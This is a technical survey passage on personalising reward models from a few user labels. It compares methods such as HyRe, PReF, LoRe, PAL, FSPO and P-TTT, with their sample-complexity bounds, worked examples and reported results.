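A reward model has far more adjustable numbers than any user has patience. The last layer alone has 4,096 in the model used by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Fifteen answers would leave nearly all of them undetermined. Few-shot fitting is possible because the system assumes that people differ along only a few directions, which it has learned from other users. The usual form is

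r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ turns a prompt x and a reply y into d numbers, called reward features, which are the same for every user. The vector w_u holds user u's d weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The example with brevity and agreement had this form, with d = 2. Barreto and colleagues point out that once the features are fixed, finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression, a simple and well-understood problem.

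The assumption greatly reduces the number of answer patterns a user can produce. If there are two features and the user makes no errors, only the direction of w_u affects the choices, so each possible user is a point on a circle. Each comparison cuts the circle in half, and fifteen comparisons cut it into at most 30 arcs. Users in the same arc give the same answers, so at most 30 of the 32,768 possible patterns can occur. With five features, the limit is 2,942. Without the assumption, the first fifteen answers would be compatible with either answer to the sixteenth question.

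A model with more directions can represent more kinds of people, but the number of labels it needs from each user for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to d, the number of directions. A model with eight directions needs about four times as many labels per user as one with two.

A short written profile can represent a user's preferences in place of a list of weights. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 label pairs on behalf of five invented users, then infer each user's profile from a sample of the labels. A second model correctly predicted 53% of the choices without a profile, 64% with one inferred from two labels, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. This method relies on the language model's knowledge of what people are like instead of directions learned from other users. GPT-4 both labelled pairs as the users and inferred their profiles, which probably made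 the task easier.

### How many labels, and from how many people?

The bound by Barreto and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers the first stage, learning from many raters. Suppose m raters each label n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a reward model's average error on these labels and its error on the whole population is at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

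W measures how much the error varies, on average, among a single rater's labels, and B measures how much the average error varies between raters. When m is large, a gap of roughly √(2gB/m) remains no matter how large n becomes.

If W = 0.05 and B = 0.01 (invented values, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1), ten labels from each of 100 raters limit the gap to 0.048 with 95% confidence. Unlimited labels from the same 100 raters lower the limit only to 0.042, while one label from each of 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.022.

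The proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the system will serve, that the error has a maximum, and that each rater's examples are independent draws. Paid volunteers are rarely such a sample. This first bound applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. A second bound covers the model that training selects, and adds a penalty that grows slowly with the variety of models training could have produced. Neither bound directly gives the number of labels a new user must supply.

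Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, address that question. In the version of their method that they analyse, each user has an ideal point in a space of possible replies, and likes a reply more the closer it lies to that point. The system learns K prototype points from its training users and describes everyone as a mixture of them, with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to one. For a new user, the expected error above that of the best model of this form is at most of the order of

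√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the number of values describing each reply, N is the number of training users, and m is now the number of labels from each user, including the new one. The expression leaves out constants and logarithms.

The second term depends on how many labels the new user provides. Keeping it the same size with twice as many prototypes takes twice as many labels, and halving it takes four times as many. In an earlier analysis without prototypes, the number of labels needed per user grew with D, which is often in the thousands, while K may be two or five.

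The first term is much less encouraging. If D is 1,000, it becomes small only when N is well above a million, and PRISM has 1,500 participants. The formula is a worst-case limit, so a system may do well with far fewer users, but the formula cannot guarantee this at today's scale. The proof also assumes that the map into the space of replies is linear, that K is smaller than both N and D, that new users come from the same population as the training users, and that the compared items are random points on a sphere, which real pairs of chatbot replies do not resemble.

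In one of PAL's experiments, ten labels from each new user were enough to predict 92% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. But the dataset had only two groups of users, one that always preferred the longer summary and one that always preferred the shorter, so one bit of information was enough to identify a user's group.

### What the assumption costs

PAL's bound compares the learned model with the best model of the same form, but even that model may suit a particular person badly. For example, a blind user whose screen reader makes tables tedious might join a system trained on sighted people who all mildly like tables. Because the training users don't differ on tables, the system may have no way to represent the new user's dislike of them. In that case, more labels bring the weights closer to the best description of this user that the model can express, but that description is still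 wrong. By the definitions in the previous section, this objective is misspecified.

Restricting the weights can also prevent a model from fitting some people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not work for a new user whose tastes lie outside every mixture of its prototypes. Eldagla and colleagues tested two methods on simulated users with opposed tastes, giving each method a single direction. The method that allowed negative weights predicted 89% of choices, while the one that did not predicted 51%, about the same as guessing.

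According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), personalisation is efficient only if the training users' weights together cover every direction that can change which reply is best.

Even the right directions are useless if noise obscures the user's weights. Eldagla and colleagues learned directions from 140 real people and then fitted weights for 60 others. With five labels each, predictions were 1.2 percentage points worse than if the system had treated everyone alike. With more labels the difference disappeared, but personal weights never gave better predictions. When the researchers planted strong artificial preferences in real PRISM data, their method found them, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real individual tastes may therefore be weaker than the planted ones, or lie outside the directions the method can learn.

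The formula also gives each user one fixed set of weights. Suppose someone prefers short answers about code and long ones about health, the preferred length scores 2 points higher in each case, and they ask about both equally often. The best-fitting weight on brevity is then zero, as it is when two groups with opposite tastes are pooled, so the system treats this user as indifferent to length.

A person may prefer different answers to the same question in different situations. Pitis and colleagues give the example of "Why is the sky blue?", where the best answer depends on whether the asker wants the science or an explanation for a five-year-old. A parent might want both in the same week.

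Because φ depends on the prompt as well as the reply, a developer can use separate features for brevity in code and brevity in health. That doubles the number of weights, and the user has to label examples from both topics.

In a tutoring simulation, Puech and colleagues fitted one linear reward to each simulated student with hindsight. These fixed weights removed 81–85% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of teaching styles. The rest came from preferences specific to one question and from the language model playing the student, which sometimes changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. Four existing methods that had to learn from the choices as they arrived removed only 17–38%. Fixed weights described these students fairly well but were hard to learn from 24 choices per student.

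## How can a new user be described by a few weights over shared reward functions?

A user's weights combine a set of reward functions that must be learned first. A developer can learn them in two ways. One is to train many small reward models on the same pooled labels and rely on randomness to make them differ. The other is to collect labels tagged by user and learn the functions that best explain how those users disagree. Either way, the functions stay fixed when a new user arrives, and only the weights change.

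### A hundred heads on one model

Lee and colleagues use the random approach in their method, hypothesis reweighting (HyRe). A pretrained reward model, the backbone, turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers. A hundred small networks, called heads, each compute their own score from this list. Together the heads add 550,000 adjustable numbers to the backbone's two billion, so running all of them takes less than 1% more computation than running the backbone alone.

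Heads trained on the same labels tend to end up alike. To keep them different, each head adds the output of a prior network, whose random weights never change, to the output of a part that learns. If a reply should score 1 according to the labels, a head whose prior network gives 4 has to learn to add −3, and a head whose prior network gives −2 has to learn to add 3. On replies unlike any in the training data, the heads haven't learned to cancel their prior networks' outputs, so their scores diverge. The developer can make the heads more varied by multiplying the prior networks' outputs by a larger constant.

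The training labels don't need to identify users. Lee and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a standard public dataset for training reward models. They justify this choice by interpreting the Bradley-Terry probabilities as the result of many people holding firm but conflicting views, which different heads might capture. In a toy test with simulated labellers who followed conflicting rules, the best-matching head agreed more closely with a new labeller when the heads were more varied. But the training does not push any head to match an actual person.

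### From errors to weights

All heads start with equal weight. The new user labels a few comparisons, and the system counts how many of these choices each head gets wrong. The weight of head k becomes

w_k = exp(−errors of head k) / (sum of exp(−errors) over all heads)

so each extra error divides a head's weight by about 2.7. Take three heads that make 0, 1 and 3 errors on five labels. The exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which add up to 1.418, and the weights are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Now suppose that on a new pair the first head scores reply A one point higher than B, and the other two score B one point higher than A. With equal weights, B would win by a third of a point. With the new weights, A wins by 0.41.

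The update is easy to reverse. If the first head gets a sixth label wrong and the others get it right, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

This is a version of Bayes' rule. The standard version multiplies each head's weight by the probability the head gave to the user's choices, which amounts to replacing the error count with cross-entropy, the sum of −ln(probability) over the labels. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one bad label can nearly eliminate a good head. Suppose a confident head gives 99.9% to four of a user's five choices and 0.1% to the fifth, which was a slip. A second, uninformative head gives every choice about 50% and happens to get two wrong. Counting errors favours the first head by 2.7 to 1, but cross-entropy favours the second by 31 to 1.

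Lee and colleagues compared the two rules on three datasets. With one label, cross-entropy did better on two of them and equally well on the third. With five labels, counting errors did better on all three. The largest gap was on questions that a model should decline to answer, where counting errors predicted 69% of preferences correctly and cross-entropy 63%. Nine further labels improved cross-entropy by less than two percentage points on each dataset, which is consistent with the explanation that it concentrates the weight on a few heads too early. Counting errors spreads the weight more widely, over the equivalent of 43 of the 100 heads on average after 20 labels.

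### What reweighting achieved

The main test was RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets that check whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies in chat, safety, reasoning and coding. The researchers adapted the weights separately to each dataset. They started with a 2-billion-parameter model, which scored 88.4% before they added any heads.

| Version of the 2B model | RewardBench accuracy |
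|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% |
| Reweighted, 1 label per dataset | 86.5% |
| Reweighted, 5 labels per dataset | 88.5% |
| Reweighted, 10 labels per dataset | 89.7% |
| Best possible weights, chosen using the test answers | 93.1% |

One label made the ensemble worse, and five only brought it level with the original model. Lee and colleagues claim gains from "1-5 labeled samples", which overstates the result for this model, though an 8-billion-parameter model improved from the first label (94.0% to 94.3%, and 95.0% with ten). Even with ten labels, the smaller model remained below its original score on the harder chat questions. The last row of the table shows that the heads contained much more useful variety than the method could exploit with ten labels.

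Each of these datasets represents a kind of task rather than a person. For example, one consists of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and another of harmless requests that only look dangerous. A strict head suits the first and a lenient head suits the second, so the gains may largely come from matching strictness to the task. Other tests used ten personas and answers pitched at five levels of education. These come closer to personalisation, but the preferences were synthetic.

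A second test used the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's dataset to compare reweighting with full fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
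| Reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |

Fine-tuning for one goal made the model less accurate than chance on the other. Reweighting changed both scores far less. Lee and colleagues write that reweighting improves the target goal while keeping or slightly improving the other, but in their own table, reweighting for harmlessness lowered helpfulness by 2.1 points. It also raised harmlessness by only 6.8 points, against 22.4 for fine-tuning. Reweighting can only mix what the heads already contain, which limits both how much it can harm the other goal and how much it can improve the target.

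The effect on written output was smaller still. When the reward model chose among summaries of Reddit posts, all of which people had already rated, equal weights gave a win rate of 61.4%, compared with 50% for random picks. The win rate was 60.0% with weights fitted to one label and 63.5% with weights fitted to sixteen.

HyRe was also compared with putting the labels in a language model's prompt. On the questions a model should decline, ten labels raised an 8-billion-parameter HyRe model from 58.6% to 71.3%, and GPT-4o-mini from 44.4% to 64.7%. The prompted model gained more, but HyRe finished higher because it started higher. On a second dataset, the prompted model gained less than HyRe.

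People's labels often cover several topics, and HyRe handled a mixture fairly well. When only one label in ten came from a mathematics dataset, it still improved on mathematics by 97% as much as it would have with mathematics labels alone. Accuracy on the other dataset, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, fell from 88.3% to 86.6% because HyRe used one set of weights for both.

HyRe gave no benefit on four datasets from WILDS, a collection of tests in which the data change between training and use, as when cameras photograph wildlife in new places. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads could not produce the required behaviour because these changes are not disagreements about preference. On a fifth WILDS dataset, which involves medical images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.2%. That change doesn't look like a disagreement about preference either, so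 the explanation is incomplete.

### Learning the functions from disagreement

Factorised methods model a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, as in the previous section. They learn these features from differences between users. Three groups published nearly the same design in 2025.

Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of a language model with d outputs, one for each reward feature. They train these features and every rater's weights together, which favors features that help predict the choices of several raters. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the d weights, which can be positive or negative. They test this with 10, 30 and 50 labels from each simulated user.

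One of their comparisons shows why the tags matter. They trained an ordinary reward model on the same data without tags, then refitted its last layer to each new user. With ten labels, it predicted choices no better than a model that did not adapt. HyRe's heads also come from untagged labels, so this result is a reason to be cautious about using it for personal taste. But the comparison did not test HyRe directly, since HyRe adds random variety that the ordinary model lacked. The simulated users also differed in arbitrary ways, such as whether they liked adverbs.

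To get closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as simulated users. They trained on all but one of these models and then adapted to the one left out, using 50 labels. Reward features matched or beat both the unadapted model and the refitted last layer in most cases. However, the test included only examples on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority, so it is little guide to how often personalisation would matter in ordinary use.

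*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats the training labels as a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. Its method, PReF, fits two smaller tables to reproduce the grid when combined. One holds each user's weights, and the other holds the difference in features between the replies in each pair.

Neither table is known in advance, and many combinations fit equally well. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no prediction. This underspecification is harmless, but it makes training unstable. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a grid, and then refines the result with a penalty on large user weights. Without that starting point, results for new users varied much more between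 training runs.

The grid has to contain pairs that several people labelled. PRISM has no such overlap, because every participant held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues added labels from language models playing the participants. With 40 labels per user, accuracy levelled off at about six shared reward functions.

A new user answers 10 to 20 questions that PReF selects to be informative, and logistic regression finds the weights. The same penalty pulls these weights towards zero, and zero weights describe someone who is indifferent between all replies. PReF therefore treats a user who has answered nothing as having no preferences, rather than as resembling the average user.

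In one test, each simulated user had two traits, such as liking concise or formal replies, which allowed 84 different users. PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. PAL, the prototype method described earlier, scored 56%, 59% and 61%. (The paper's table calls these figures win rates against unpersonalised replies, while its text describes a measure of how well each method ranks pairs.)

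*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model and a stricter rule for the weights. It leaves the backbone unchanged and learns a single matrix that converts the backbone's 4,096 output numbers into between 2 and 50 basis rewards. A new user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. *LoRe* fits these weights to nine labels per simulated user in one dataset, 50 per person in a dataset of Reddit summaries, and about four per person in PRISM.

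With nine labels, LoRe predicted 93% of the choices of simulated users who mostly followed one of ten public reward models, compared with 86% for a pooled reward model. But Bose and colleagues had created each user as a weighted average of the ten models, which is the form LoRe assumes, so the test could not measure how well LoRe predicts the choices of users who do not fit that form.

### Prototypes and uncertain weights

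PAL, by Chen and colleagues, also describes each user as a mixture, but one version mixes ideal points instead of reward functions. Ideal points can represent a preference for a middle value, such as preferring a reply of about 200 words to one of 50 or 500, whereas a single weight on length can only favour longer or shorter replies.

The two designs are closer than they look. If a is the user's ideal point and A and B are the positions of two replies, the difference between their squared distances from a is

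|A − a|² − |B − a|² = |A|² − |B|² − 2(A − B) · a

The user's point appears only in the last term, where it multiplies a difference between the replies. PAL therefore also amounts to a few personal weights over shared functions, plus the first two terms, which are the same for everyone. In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so what a user wants can vary with the question. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

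Before a new user has labelled anything, PAL can give them the average weights of the known users. It then fits their weights to 10 or 20 labels. On the Reddit summaries with simulated readers who cared only about length, another method, which treats all new users alike, predicted 91% of choices for known users but only 55% for new ones.

All the methods so far produce a single estimate of the user's weights, whether they have three labels or fifty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) try to track how reliable that estimate is. They use data from many users to learn the basis rewards, a position for each basis in a shared preference space, and an encoder network that reads labelled comparisons. The encoder maps each of a new user's comparisons to an estimated position in that space,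 with a variance that is larger when the evidence is less clear.

The method then averages the positions, weighting each by one over its variance. In one dimension, suppose a clear comparison puts the user at 1 with variance 1, and an unclear one puts them at −1 with variance 4. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the combined position is (1 − 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6, and the combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Most of the user's weight goes to bases with a similar position and spread. A new user requires no fitting, since one pass through the encoder gives the answer.

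Training also accounts for uncertainty. Suppose two bases have equal weight, and one scores reply A three points above B while the other scores it one point below. The average difference is 1, which in the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The variance of the two differences is 4, and the method's correction divides the average by √(1 + 4π/8), or 1.6, which lowers the chance to 65%. Pairs on which a user's bases disagree therefore have less influence on training.

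Lee, Kweon and colleagues report higher accuracy than PReF, LoRe and PAL on three benchmarks. However, their measure does not cleanly separate a lack of information about a user from evidence that the user has mixed tastes. Weights spread over several bases may reflect either, and the correction treats both alike. The combined variance also does not depend on whether the comparisons agree, so two equally clear comparisons give the same variance whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

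### When the functions collapse or the user does not fit

All of these methods can fail even if they fit the weights correctly. The shared reward functions may have become so similar that mixing them has no effect, or the user may have preferences that no mixture can represent.

| Method | What describes the new user | Labels from each new user or dataset | What remains if all shared functions become identical |
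|---|---|---|---|
| HyRe | 100 non-negative weights that add up to one | 1 to 40 | The same scores for everyone |
| Reward features | Weights of either sign | 10, 30 or 50 | One preference, which can be stronger, weaker or reversed |
| PReF | Weights of either sign, pulled towards zero | 5 to 20 (15 in a study with volunteers) | One preference, which can be stronger, weaker or reversed |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that add up to one | About 4, 9 or 50 | The same scores for everyone |
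| PAL | Non-negative weights that add up to one | 10 or 20 | The same scores for everyone |
| Variational reward factorisation | Non-negative weights that add up to one, computed by an encoder | A small reference set | The same scores for everyone |

The last column follows from algebra. If every function equals φ, the weighted sum is φ times the total of the weights. When that total must be one, the result is φ for every user, whatever they chose. When the weights are free, the total can be 3, 0 or −2, so the system can at least distinguish people who like something from people who dislike it.

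Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general guarantee against collapse. They rely on the random prior networks, which worked in their preference tests. Variational reward factorisation adds a training penalty when two bases are too close together. The penalty applies to the bases' positions in the preference space, not to the scores they give, so two well-separated bases could in principle still reward the same replies. Barreto and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, that with too many features the model can become a separate reward model for each training rater, with nothing shared that would help a new user.

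Whether weights can be negative matters most for a user whose tastes fall outside the range of the known users. Suppose that, with weights on brevity and agreement as before, the system has learned two shared functions, (2, 0) for people who like brevity and (0, 2) for people who like agreement. A new user with weights (3, −1) loves brevity and somewhat dislikes agreement. If the weights on the shared functions can take any value, 1.5 times the first function minus 0.5 times the second describes this user exactly. If they must be non-negative and add up to one, the closest match is (2, 0), which ignores agreement. Shown two equally short replies, this user would pick the more critical one 73% of the time, but the system would predict 50%. This is a small case of misspecification and a milder version of the failure in Eldagla and colleagues' simulation with opposed tastes.

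The restriction also limits overfitting when there are only a few labels, because free weights can take extreme values that fit the user's labelling mistakes. Lee and colleagues defend HyRe's restriction on these grounds. Which rule is better therefore depends on how many labels the user gives and how well the training users represent that user.

Even free weights cannot supply a feature that all the functions lack, such as accuracy in the earlier example, and the finished weights may not reveal the problem. In HyRe, heads that make 2, 3 and 5 errors on five labels receive exactly the same weights as heads that make 0, 1 and 3, because the weights depend only on the differences between error counts. In the first case, even the head with the largest weight gets two of the five choices wrong. Checking the error counts before converting them into weights would give some warning.

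The remedies all involve changing more than the weights. Barreto and colleagues note that a developer can add hand-made features, such as ones for safety or factual accuracy, to the learned ones. Chen and colleagues propose learning new prototypes as new kinds of user appear. If the user supplies enough labels, the system can also fine-tune the model itself. On the medical images, HyRe beat fine-tuning with four and eight labelled examples, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew towards 32.

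## How can a model learn to read a user's choices, or update its weights on them?

In-context conditioning puts a user's labelled comparisons into a language model's input, ahead of the next question, instead of reducing the user to a few weights. The model's own weights stay the same for everyone, and only the input changes. Any chatbot can attempt this, but ordinary training gives it little practice at inferring one person's taste from a list of choices.

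Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, trained a small model to adapt to a user's feedback, using the choices of three invented groups. Over 15 rounds of feedback, it adapted to members of each group. The test used lists of numbers and four possible answers rather than language. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), by Singh and colleagues, applies the same idea to open-ended questions.

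### Each user as a training task

At each training step, FSPO picks one user from the training data and puts a few of that user's comparisons, usually four or eight, into the model's input, marked to show which response the user preferred. FSPO then takes another comparison by the same user that is not in the input and measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response. The loss depends only on this held-out comparison. When the same user comes up again, FSPO draws a different set of examples.

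A model that treats everyone alike does badly on this test because users disagree about the held-out pairs, so training favours models that learn from the examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, since the model is trained to learn new people's preferences rather than one person's.

FSPO trains the policy directly, as DPO does. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the preferred response's probability, minus the same quantity for the rejected response. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. The best version of FSPO uses a related loss called IPO, which sets a target:

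loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so a gap of 8 gives the same loss as a gap of 2. This discourages widening the gap indefinitely on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

In an optional extra step, the model writes a description of the user and then answers with that description in its context. Singh and colleagues train this step by comparing descriptions the model has written and marking as better the one closer in meaning to the user's true profile. This requires a true profile for every training user, which is easy to supply when the users are invented.

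### Inventing the users

No public dataset had enough comparisons from enough real people, so Singh and colleagues generated 1.378 million for training and testing. The comparisons cover three tasks: reviewing films and books, explaining things at the right educational level, and answering general questions for 1,500 invented people.

For the general questions, a language model began with a short profile based on age, gender and region. GPT-4o wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others tied to a trait, such as questions about retirement for older people. To make the responses differ, a model listed several viewpoints on each question, then wrote a response from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints included watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class. The average similarity between responses to the same question was 0.94 for one small model at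 ordinary randomness, and fell to 0.71 when several models wrote the responses.

A language model then chose between responses on behalf of each profile. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and Singh and colleagues discarded pairs where its choice changed.

Many profiles were too vague for a judge to label pairs consistently. If a profile omits diet, the judge may prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next, and no method can learn a consistent taste from those labels. Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o go through the pairs one at a time. When the profile did not settle the choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a sentence to the profile that would lead any later judge to the same choice. One profile described a 22-year-old woman who enjoys local festivals. For a question about starting a career in digital marketing, GPT-4o added that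 she prefers hands-on experience and connecting with local communities. A judge then relabelled all the pairs using the finished profile.

The refinement reduced the average uncertainty of the judge's choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where a coin toss is 0.69. This is roughly the difference between a judge who picks the same response 66% of the time and one who does so 97% of the time. A user as consistent as the second judge would repeat an earlier choice about 94% of the time. The ten real people in the repeat test described earlier did so 68% of the time, so FSPO learned from choices far more consistent than those of its eventual users.

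Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because a model can apply what it learned from one person to another only if their preferences overlap.

### Results with synthetic users

In the main test, neither the invented people nor the questions had appeared in training. GPT-4o, given the person's profile, compared each method's answer with that of the unmodified 3-billion-parameter starting model.

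| Method | Win rate on general questions |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% |
| Starting model with the user's comparisons in its input | 63.2% |
| IPO training on everyone's choices, ignoring the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3% |
| Starting model given the true profile | 90.9% |

In the third row, training on the pooled choices raised the win rate by 22 points without any knowledge of the user, so only about 10 of FSPO's 33 points can be attributed to personalisation. With up to four labels, FSPO did no better than training on the pooled choices. Its win rate was 65.7% with one label, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight.

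On explanations for 550 users with different educational backgrounds, FSPO won 91.8% of comparisons, against 81.4% for the starting model with examples in its input. On reviews, it won 80.4% for the kinds of user it had trained on and 73.6% for new combinations of tastes, such as a preference for short, negative reviews. The judge in all these tests used the same sort of profile that had produced the training labels. FSPO also did better in a small study with real people, described in a later section.

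### Compressing the labels into a vector

Labelled comparisons take up a lot of input, since each contains two whole responses. Encoder methods turn them into a short list of numbers. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a design known as a neural process:

z = h₂(average of h₁(chosen, rejected) over the user's comparisons)

One network, h₁, converts each comparison into a list of numbers. The method averages these lists across comparisons, and a second network, h₂, turns the average into the vector z. A reward model then uses z to score any response. Averaging lets the method accept any number of comparisons, in any order, without the order affecting the result.

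Variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues, works similarly, but its encoder produces a range of plausible vectors, described by a mean and a spread. A wide spread can represent uncertainty about a user who has supplied few labels.

In a toy problem with two kinds of user, Kobalczyk and colleagues' model predicted 75% of choices with no labels, 80% with one, 94% with five and 97% with ten. They also worked out how much a single label can reveal. Suppose half of all users always choose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the two qualities have correlation ρ across responses. Even the best possible method, given one choice, mistakes the kind of user with probability

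1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

One label identifies the user if the two kinds of user would choose differently. Otherwise the system has to guess and is wrong half the time, so its error rate is half the share of pairs on which the two kinds agree. The error rate is 0 when ρ = −1, 25% when ρ = 0, 37% when ρ = 0.7 and 50% when ρ = 1.

Correlated qualities also cause problems during training. When Kobalczyk and colleagues trained encoders on real chatbot responses, the encoder was much worse at telling the two kinds of user apart if they disagreed on only half of its training pairs, because it had seen too few cases in which identifying the user made a difference. In their most favourable result, a model given ten labels did nearly as well as a separate reward model for each kind of user, but the data contained only pairs on which the two kinds disagreed.

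### Compressing the labels into words

If the system infers that a user likes agreement when the user actually likes brevity, nobody can see the mistake by looking at z. A written summary makes the mistake visible, so the user can correct it. But a summary loses detail, because a statement that someone "prefers practical answers" does not record how strong the preference was or which comparisons supported it.

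In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) tested how much information such summaries contain about a person. They had GPT-4 guess the choices of 50 famous people, then asked a 7-billion-parameter model to infer each person's background and preferences from examples of those choices. They scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference that GPT-4 wrote knowing the person's name. The overlap was 0.23, against 0.22 with the reference for a randomly chosen person. GPT-4's own inferences scored 0.29, against 0.26. Counting shared words penalises correct paraphrases, but it does so in both comparisons, so the summaries probably contained little that was specific to the person. Training a model with these summaries in its input still helped it personalise, particularly on topics where people's preferences clashed.

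FSPO's descriptions helped more, perhaps because training rewarded their accuracy, but they can still be inaccurate. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who values long-term financial security. In the model's description, she values personal growth above material wealth and has an interest in environmental sustainability that isn't in her profile, and her travel writing is missing. When asked about volunteering, the model suggested community gardens and conservation work.

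PLUS, another summary method, trains the summariser as well as the reward model that reads its summaries. In tests reported in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), PLUS predicted between 51% and 59% of choices, slightly fewer than a reward model given the raw comparisons.

### Swapping the labels

In the same work, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether models with comparisons in their input use the labels showing which response the user preferred. They trained reward models on simulated users, with four comparisons in each input. Then they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some comparisons and changed nothing else. They kept only swaps after which every simulated user consistent with the new labels would make the opposite choice on the test pair. They also counted only predictions that had been right before the swap, so a model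 that used the labels properly should have reversed all of them.

The models kept 85.95% of these predictions.

On one dataset, adding the comparisons to the input raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for one model and from 50% to nearly 100% for another. So the models used the questions and responses in the examples but largely disregarded the labels. Accuracy on new pairs from that dataset was only 53% and 52%.

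Memorisation would explain this pattern. The dataset has two kinds of user, those who prefer the more helpful response and those who prefer the more honest one. If a pair of responses appears in training once for each kind of user, with opposite labels, a model that sees no examples of the user's choices cannot get more than half the labels right. Adding any text that differs between the two cases, even irrelevant questions, lets the model memorise which answer goes with which text. It can then score almost perfectly in training without learning anything about preferences.

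Explicitly telling the model to pay attention to the labels, in both training and testing, didn't reliably help. The share of predictions that reversed rose from 7% to 9% on one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% on another.

The experiment is strong evidence about these reward models, but weaker evidence about in-context conditioning in general. The models had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Accuracy on new pairs was near 50%, so many of the correct predictions must have been right by chance, and there is no reason to expect those predictions to reverse when the labels are reversed.

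Wang and colleagues did not test FSPO, which is less prone to this kind of memorising because it draws new examples each time a user comes up again. Its results on reviews would also be hard to explain if it ignored the labels, since users with opposite tastes choose between the same sorts of review. Its results on general questions are weaker evidence that it uses the labels, because some of those questions are tied to a user's age or gender. The model may be able to guess who is asking from the questions alone, and more examples would improve that guess even if it ignored the labels. Swapping FSPO's labels would show whether it uses them.

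### Writing the labels into the weights

Wang and colleagues' own remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), makes the label part of the arithmetic. The reward model reads each of the user's comparisons once. From inside the network it takes a list of numbers summarising the chosen response, k⁺, and another summarising the rejected one, k⁻. It then changes one of its weight matrices, W:

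W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η sets the size of the change, and v is a direction derived from the part of the model that computes the score. In effect, the change raises a new response's score to the extent that its summary k resembles the chosen response's summary more than the rejected one's.

Suppose each summary has two numbers, with k⁺ = (3, 1) and k⁻ = (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1). With η = 0.5, and v chosen so that one unit along it adds one point, a new response C with summary (2, 0) gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. A response D with summary (0, 2) loses 1 point, so the comparison raises C by three points relative to D. If the user had preferred the other response, the difference would be (−2, 1), and C would have dropped three points relative to D.

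Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer version, reversing every label exactly reverses the personal adjustment. The final prediction reverses only if that adjustment is larger than the lead one response already had in the shared model. In the swapping test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of its predictions, compared with 14.05% for models that had the comparisons in their input.

| Method (0.5-billion-parameter model, four labels) | Helpful or honest users | Four kinds of user | Mixtures of ten reward models |
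|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta-learned starting weights | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT's largest gain over the best earlier method was 5.85 points, in the first column, and its average gain over both model sizes was 3.94 points. It was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the comparisons in the input, because the model does not have to process them again when it scores new responses. All the users were simulated. P-TTT still got a quarter of the choices wrong in the first column, where there are only two kinds of user and one bit is enough to tell them apart.

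The simplified version of P-TTT reduces a user's labels to the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻. It closely resembles the weighted features in the previous section, but it uses thousands of features and sets their weights by a fixed formula instead of fitting them. Where the labels don't determine the weights, the formula sets them by assumption. For the earlier user who always picked the shorter, more agreeable response, it gives the two features equal credit if the summary records both, although the labels favour no particular split.

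### Updating on few labels without overfitting

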